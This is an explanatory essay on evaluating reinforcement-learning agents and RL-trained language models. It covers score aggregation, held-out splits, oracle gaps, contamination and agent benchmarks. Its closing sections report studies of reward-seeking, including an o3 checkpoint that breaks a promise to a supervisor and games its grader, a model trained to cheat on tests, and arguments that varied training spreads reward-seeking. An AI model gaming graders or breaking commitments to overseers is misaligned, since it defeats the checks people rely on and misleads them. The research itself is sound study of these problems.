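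The average scores that Henderson and colleagues reported for four methods on simulated robots are a real example. The last row of the table gives the number of other methods that each method beats on more than half of the robots.

| Robot | DDPG | ACKTR | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 | 3,888 | 1,255 | 3,043 |
| Hopper | 1,632 | 2,546 | 2,965 | 2,715 |
| Walker | 1,582 | 2,285 | 3,072 | 2,926 |
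| Swimmer | 31 | 50 | 214 | 107 |
| Raw average | 2,071 | 2,192 | 1,876 | 2,198 |
| Methods beaten | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

TRPO is the best method on three of the four robots but has the lowest raw average. Swimmer hardly affects the average, although TRPO scores twice as high there as the next-best method.

Normalisation puts the games on a common scale:

$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\text{low}}}{x_{\text{high}} - x_{\text{low}}}.$$

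Atari scores are usually normalised so that random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. For Procgen, Agarwal and colleagues recommend normalising with each game's estimated minimum and maximum scores instead of using percentages of PPO's score. One game can still dominate a normalised average. Two Atari methods scored above 50 on the human-normalised scale in James Bond, and a score of 50 in one of 55 games adds 0.9 to the average, nearly as much as human-level play in all of them.

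Counting wins avoids having to put scores from different environments on a common scale. The sign test checks whether one method beats another in more environments than chance would explain. To reach the 5% level in a two-sided test, a method must win in 13 of Procgen's 16 games, or in 61 of 100 environments. Winning on three of four robots, as TRPO does against each rival, is far too few.

To compare more than two candidates, Whiteson and colleagues use Copeland's method, a voting rule. In each pairing of candidates, each environment counts as one vote for the candidate that scored higher there, and the candidate that wins the most pairings ranks first. The last row of the table shows such a count. It ranks TRPO first and DDPG last, but it doesn't reflect the size of DDPG's lead on HalfCheetah.

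In their tile-coding experiment, when they pooled variants of Mountain Car, Acrobot and Puddle World, the adaptive agent with the highest average score lost to the one chosen by Copeland's voting method in significantly more than half of the environments. They prefer counting wins when environments differ this much, and averages when the environments are similar and their distribution reflects real conditions, such as the winds a helicopter will meet.

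## Do held-out tests still work for language models trained by reinforcement learning?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across much of the web, which is called pretraining, and many then improve it with reinforcement learning. In this setting, the prompt is the first observation, and the policy is the probability the model gives each possible next piece. A level is one problem, such as an algebra exercise or a bug to fix in a program. The reward usually comes from an automatic checker, which compares the final answer with a stored one or runs tests on the program.

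A held-out test of a language model follows the same steps as one of a CoinRun agent: train on some problems, freeze the model and score it on others. But a CoinRun agent starts from random weights, so it can't have seen a test level before training, whereas a language model's pretraining data may include the test problems and their solutions. That data also includes text about how people test and grade models, which can affect what the model does when it expects to be graded.

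Language models can also do much of the task before reinforcement learning begins. With no further training, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solves 68.8% of the test problems in MATH, a set of competition exercises. A score of 74% after training is hard to interpret without that starting figure.

### The Oracle Performance Gap

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tried to find out whether held-out problems still tell us anything about such models. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another copy, the "oracle", directly on its test problems. Then they scored both on the test problems. If $P(M)$ is the share of test problems that model $M$ solves with a single answer, the Oracle Performance Gap is

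$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P(M_{\text{oracle}}) - P(M_{\text{train}})}{P(M_{\text{oracle}})}.$$

This is the earlier idea of an agent trained on the test conditions, except that the oracle is trained on the same problems used for scoring. Chen and colleagues interpret a large gap as a sign that the benchmark is a real challenge, and a gap near zero as a sign that it can't be used to distinguish generalisation from simple pattern matching.

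They used two sizes of Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, and four benchmarks. GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH and DeepScaler contain competition mathematics, and HeadQA contains multiple-choice questions from Spanish medical exams. They trained the models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to each problem and makes the better ones more likely. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

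| Benchmark | Model | Untrained | Trained on training problems | Trained on test problems | OPG, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3B | 62.2 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 0.0 |
| MATH | 7B | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.1 |
| GSM8K | 3B | 83.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 1.1 |
| GSM8K | 7B | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.2 |
| DeepScaler | 3B | 33.4 | 35.2 | 35.0 | −0.8 |
| DeepScaler | 7B | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.7 |
| HeadQA | 3B | 55.0 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 0.5 |
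| HeadQA | 7B | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.5 |

Practising on the test problems gave almost no advantage. The gaps were much larger with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given solutions. In that comparison, the models in the "training problems" column learned from worked solutions written by a stronger model.

| Benchmark | Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned on training problems | Fine-tuned on test problems | OPG, % |
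|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3B | 62.2 | 31.0 | 40.0 | 22.5 |
| MATH | 7B | 68.8 | 42.0 | 64.2 | 34.6 |
| GSM8K | 3B | 83.0 | 64.8 | 68.1 | 4.8 |
| GSM8K | 7B | 88.4 | 75.4 | 79.0 | 4.7 |
| DeepScaler | 3B | 33.4 | 22.6 | 27.0 | 16.5 |
| DeepScaler | 7B | 35.7 | 23.5 | 36.8 | 36.0 |
| HeadQA | 3B | 55.0 | 41.2 | 55.0 | 25.0 |
| HeadQA | 7B | 52.2 | 35.5 | 52.2 | 32.0 |

Chen and colleagues also tried a second algorithm (DAPO), a model from another family (Llama-3-8B), three benchmarks outside mathematics, and various training and sampling settings, and the near-zero gap for reinforcement learning stayed below 2% each time. They concluded that a good score on unseen problems is no longer enough to show generalisation, and that current benchmarks can't reliably distinguish further progress.

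### Did the models simply generalise?

A more ordinary explanation is that the model has already learned all it can about the benchmark from the training problems, so it gains little from seeing the test problems. CoinRun's generalisation gap also nearly closed once there were enough training levels, and OpenAI's researchers took this to mean that the agents had learned to play the game, not that held-out levels had stopped working.

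HeadQA fits this explanation well. The 7B model gained 23.0 points on questions it hadn't trained on, and the oracle gained 23.4, so training on other questions produced 98% of the available improvement. The 7B model may mostly have learned to give its answers in the expected form, rather than learned more medicine, because it scored lower than the 3B model before training, and training on a tenth of the questions raised its score to 72.9%.

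Because the formula divides by the whole score, it understates the gap when the untrained model was already good. On GSM8K, the 3B model gained 4.0 points when trained on the training problems and 5.0 when trained on the test problems. It therefore missed about a fifth of the possible gain, but the formula gives a gap of only 1.1%.

The oracle is also a weak yardstick. Chen and colleagues describe it as an upper bound reached through memorisation, but the 7B oracle solved only 74% of the MATH problems it had practised on for five rounds. By comparison, the maze agents of Zhang and colleagues had memorised 1,000 arbitrary mazes almost perfectly. GRPO itself offers a likely reason. It gives answer $g$, with reward $r_g$, the advantage

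$$A_g = \frac{r_g - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem's answers and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every answer is wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the problem from its reward. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers at a time. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time will produce five wrong answers in $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$ of attempts. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model the solution, while this kind of reinforcement learning only tells it whether its own answer was right. It is therefore hard to memorise solutions this way, even with the test problems in hand.

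The large gaps in the supervised results don't show what to expect from a sound benchmark, because they come from fine-tuning that made the models worse. Every model fine-tuned on training problems scored below the untrained model, and only one of the eight fine-tuned oracles scored above it. The two HeadQA oracles match the untrained models to the second decimal place, which may be a copying error.

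A benchmark with a zero gap can still rank methods. Two methods can each do as well as their own oracle and still solve very different numbers of problems, much as PPO and IDAAC performed very differently in Plunder despite similar generalisation gaps. A method that teaches the model nothing also has a zero gap. This weakens the check on Llama-3-8B, because Chen and colleagues list no scores for it from before training.

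The measurements are less certain than they appear. Chen and colleagues scored each model ten times, and their intervals show how much its sampled answers vary. The intervals don't include variation between training runs, which could easily exceed gaps of half a point.

The results better support the view that these models generalise within each benchmark than the view that held-out problems no longer measure generalisation. But Chen and colleagues are right that models' success on more problems of the same kind is weak evidence that they can solve different kinds.

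### Harder tests of the same models

Chen and colleagues then changed what they held out. In one experiment, they varied how similar the test problems were to the training problems. They pooled 44,785 problems and used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that similar problems lie close together. They trained on the 2,000 problems nearest the centre of one cluster, sorted the rest by distance from those 2,000, and drew 80 test problems from each of five distance bands. The table shows how many percentage points the trained models gained over the untrained ones.

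| Model | Nearest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The gain shrinks steadily with distance in both models, which is fairly good evidence that training on a narrow set helps mainly with similar problems. Chen and colleagues also describe the training as harmful for distant problems, but that is less certain because a loss of 2.5 points is two problems out of 80.

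Another experiment used a language model to sort MATH problems into five levels of difficulty, then trained a separate model on each level. The five 7B models had similar averages across all the levels, from 78.6% to 80.1%. But on the hardest level, the model trained there solved 64% of the problems, while the one trained on the easiest level solved 52%. Because the average hides this difference, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting scores by difficulty.

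Much of the difference comes from scoring each model on its own training problems. On a separate test, models trained at the same two levels solved 52.5% and 50% of the hardest problems, and the untrained model also solved 50%. The model trained on the hardest level solved 94.5% of the easiest problems, compared with 95.5% for the untrained model, which is weak evidence for Chen and colleagues' inference that skills carry over from hard problems to easy ones but not the other way. The 3B results support their claim better because training on the hardest level raised the average on the separate test from 69% to 78.5%, while training on the easiest raised it only to 72%. But they picked each model's checkpoint by its score on that same test, which inflates the results.

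The last experiment replaced a familiar rule with an invented one, such as doing addition and subtraction before multiplication and division. An answer counted as correct only if it followed the new rule. The 3B model's accuracy fell from 64.2% on ordinary problems to 36.0% on the altered ones, and the 7B model's fell from 74.8% to 41.2%. In one example, the model had to evaluate $\frac{3x-2}{x-2}$ at $x = 0$. The invented order gives $3 \times (0 - 2) = -6$ in the numerator and $-2$ in the denominator, so the answer is 3. The model applied the usual order and answered 1.

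Faulty problems can explain only a little of the drop, since three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 95% of them solvable. But Chen and colleagues didn't run this test on the models from before reinforcement learning, so it's unclear whether that training reduced the failure, worsened it or left it unchanged. The failure may date from pretraining, where the models saw many examples of the ordinary rule.

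### Problems the model has already read

All of this assumes that the test problems were new to the model before reinforcement learning began. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives strong reasons to doubt that for Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, was shown only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used selection from the MATH test set. It reproduced the missing text exactly for more than half of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for about 4%. On a set of problems published after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model's rate was zero.

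This is called contamination, and it makes a held-out score more like a second training score. It could also produce a near-zero Oracle Performance Gap, because if a model has already seen both the training and test problems, training on either set may just make it better at using what it has stored. Chen and colleagues tried to rule out leakage by noting that their trained models beat the untrained ones, but training can improve a contaminated model too.

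*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that such an improvement can prove very little. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, whether or not its answers were right, raised its MATH-500 score by about 21 points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. The same random rewards did little or nothing for models from the Llama and OLMo families. A researcher who tested a new reward only on the Qwen model could easily have mistaken a useless signal for a good one.

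The two teams explain the gain differently. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen often works through problems by writing computer code, even when it can't run the code, and that training made this already successful habit more common. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to contamination. To test this, they generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have read, and on those only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Both explanations can be partly true, since a habit can help a model retrieve a memorised answer. Both are also reasons to test more than one model family, include a random reward as a control, and use problems that are newer than the model or come from a generator. Procedural generation is thus as useful for arithmetic as it was for platform games, though here its value is that the model can't have read the problems before.

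Small tests also give noisy scores. The American mathematics contest AIME has only 30 questions a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on such small tests had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points when only the random seed for sampling answers changed. Many published gains from reinforcement learning shrank considerably under uniform test conditions. Sampling more answers per question reduces the noise, but it doesn't make 30 questions representative of mathematics.

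### Splits for language-model agents

A language model can also act as an agent that uses tools or exchanges messages over many steps. Evaluators can then vary more than the wording of a problem, and recent benchmarks hold out several factors separately.

*DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2026) builds networks of such agents. Each agent can see its own tools and can message only its immediate neighbours. One agent receives a task that needs particular tools, most of them elsewhere in the network, and has to get their outputs through the other agents. A secret key determines every tool's output, which removes one route to contamination because an agent can't work out the result from the tool's name or from anything it read in pretraining.

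Cheng and colleagues trained models on part of this family and held out the rest as follows.

| Factor | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | About 90% of tasks | The other 10% |
| Network size | 10 or 50 agents | 100, 500 or 1,000 agents |
| Network type | Random links, or a few highly connected hubs | Links mainly between agents with similar tools |

With this design, a researcher could tell a model that fails on new tasks from one that can't cope with larger networks. However, Cheng and colleagues built the tasks in families, where a harder task often extends an easier one and reuses its input and tools. They split the tasks by individual identifier, so a held-out task may have a close relative in training. Holding out whole families would fix this, as holding out whole patients does in the medical example.

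The results so far can't show whether the design works. Cheng and colleagues report only overall scores, which are extremely low. A Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion weights completed 0.8% of tasks after supervised fine-tuning and 0.5% after GRPO. The best of their training methods, in which the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that can see the correct routes, reached 5.7%. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion weights, completed 1.5% of tasks before training, 0.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 0.2% after GRPO, which started from the fine-tuned version. With scores this close to zero, even separate results for each split would mostly show that the models hadn't learned the task. Measures that give partial credit might be more informative. After GRPO, the 4-billion-weight model scored 46.8 out of 100 for collaboration, which gives credit for finding the right tools and using their outputs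 correctly.

*LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports clearer differences. Qwen3-8B learned to play simplified poker by imitating an expert program that picks good actions but never explains them. In the LeAct method, the model sees the expert's choice, writes eight possible explanations, and learns from up to two that most increase its probability of choosing the expert's action. This is supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, but the study's way of holding out positions applies equally to both.

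The Flop Hold'em test used 20,000 situations held out at random from about a billion possible ones. The test in Leduc Hold'em, a much smaller game, used held-out card ranks. The models trained with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the test used 3, 5, 7, 9 and jack. Only the jack lies outside the training range, so this is largely interpolation. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's action probabilities are from the expert's, with 0 for a perfect match.

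| Method | Random hold-out, Flop Hold'em | New card ranks, Leduc Hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | 0.0321 | 2.462 |
| Imitation without explanations | 0.0145 | 2.110 |
| Training on its own best attempts | 0.0053 | 2.071 |
| LeAct | 0.0019 | 0.716 |

On the random hold-out, the model that learned from its own best attempts was almost three times as close to the expert as plain imitation. With new card ranks, the two were practically tied. LeAct led by a factor of nearly three in both tests. The two tests used different games, which may explain the difference, so these results don't establish that a random hold-out overstates some methods and not others. Running both kinds of split on Leduc would show whether the split or the game is responsible.

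Leduc allows one comparison within the same game. When Yang and colleagues trained LeAct on all the ranks, its divergence was 0.037, about a nineteenth of its divergence on unseen ranks. They acknowledge that their method makes failure on new ranks less severe but doesn't transfer cleanly. They also reported each method's results from the training round with the best evaluation score, which favours methods with several rounds, though probably not by enough to explain a threefold lead.

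### Right answers for different reasons

None of these splits can distinguish two models that would answer every problem in them the same way. Tests on CoinRun had this weakness until researchers moved the coin. When a language model is trained, its reward always comes through a grader, the automatic process that scores its answers. One model may aim to do what its developers intended, while another may aim for whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, the two models behave identically, and new problems with the same kind of grader won't reveal the difference.

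Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated these motives by changing what a model believes about its grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that such beliefs affect its behaviour. In one of their examples, a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model had to produce a random odd number, but answered 4 when a stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers.

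Telling a model what the grader wants is an unreliable test, because a capable model may recognise the setup and give the answer it thinks the testers hope for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes models doing this. The researchers instead trained models on invented articles, textbook pages and similar documents written as if some claim about the grader were true.

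The procedure uses two copies of the same model. One learns that the grader prefers a feature $f$, such as a certain way of writing loops in a program, and that another authority, such as the company's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. Both then do the same tasks, and the measure is

$$\text{Grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

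where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the feature appears, and $G$ and $D$ are the preferences of the grader and the other authority. If a model always follows the grader, the gap is 1. If it always follows the other authority, the gap is −1, and if it ignores both, the gap is 0. Teaching only one belief wouldn't be enough. A model might use the feature more often just because the documents mention it, or because it assumes that users want the same thing as the grader.

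Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, tended to rise during reinforcement learning. Gaps between pairs of authorities that didn't include the grader changed much less.

In the task with the most striking results, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then can't finish without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

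| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If the models assumed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint would look more honest than the other. An ordinary honesty test could therefore rank the checkpoints in the wrong order, depending on what each model assumed about the grading. Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so chance in individual answers can't explain differences this large.

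The researchers checked the measure on models with known tendencies. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority: the user, the grader or the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right authority each time. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests for reward. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

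The rise during o3's training is harder to interpret, because later checkpoints might have learned the documents better, which would enlarge an existing preference for the grader. The comparisons between other authorities don't fully rule this out, since a model that treats users and leadership equally would have a gap near zero however well it had learned them. The checkpoints also come from a single training run.

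The result may not apply to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, and did not find the effect. One negative result on a different model doesn't overturn the finding on o3, but together with the Qwen results with random rewards, it is a good reason not to generalise from one model family.

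### Could more varied training make it worse?

Moving the coin in a few of CoinRun's training levels made agents much less likely to run past it. Varying the training problems may not reduce reward-seeking in the same way. New problems weaken a habit that works only on the old ones, but each new problem comes with a grader, so training still rewards aiming to satisfy graders.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how training can spread a trait that nobody meant to reward. They use the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe how natural selection changes a population. In its simplest form, let $z$ be 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, and let $w$ be the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability. The share of answers with the trait then changes by

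$$\Delta \bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z),$$

the covariance between the two. Suppose half of a model's answers mention the grader, and a training step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.1 and of the others by 0.9. The share rises from 50% to 55%, even if mentioning the grader did nothing to earn the reward and merely tended to occur in better answers. In experiments with GRPO, Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their equation closely matched the changes they measured.

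Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a related framework for the pressures that make traits more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, training on more varied environments should favour strategies that work in all of them, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could start out much rarer than other strategies and still come to dominate if training was varied enough.

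A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Suppose a model is initially 1,000 times as likely to use a habit suited to one environment as to reason about its grader. Training runs for 10,000 steps and multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.001 at each step where that strategy earns reward. With a single environment, both strategies earn reward at every step and grow about 22,000-fold, so the habit stays 1,000 times as likely. With ten environments, each gets 1,000 steps. A habit that earns reward in only one of them grows 2.7-fold, while reasoning about the grader still grows 22,000-fold and ends up about eight times as likely as the habit.

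The calculation assumes that reasoning about the grader works equally well on every task and that no honest strategy does. But a model that tries to do what each task requires would also benefit from variety, and it would earn just as much reward when the grader is accurate. Because variety helps both general strategies, which one wins depends on how common each is at the start and how often the grader makes mistakes that a reward-seeking model can exploit.

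The o3 results don't test the prediction, because the later checkpoints had received more training, not the same amount spread over more varied tasks.
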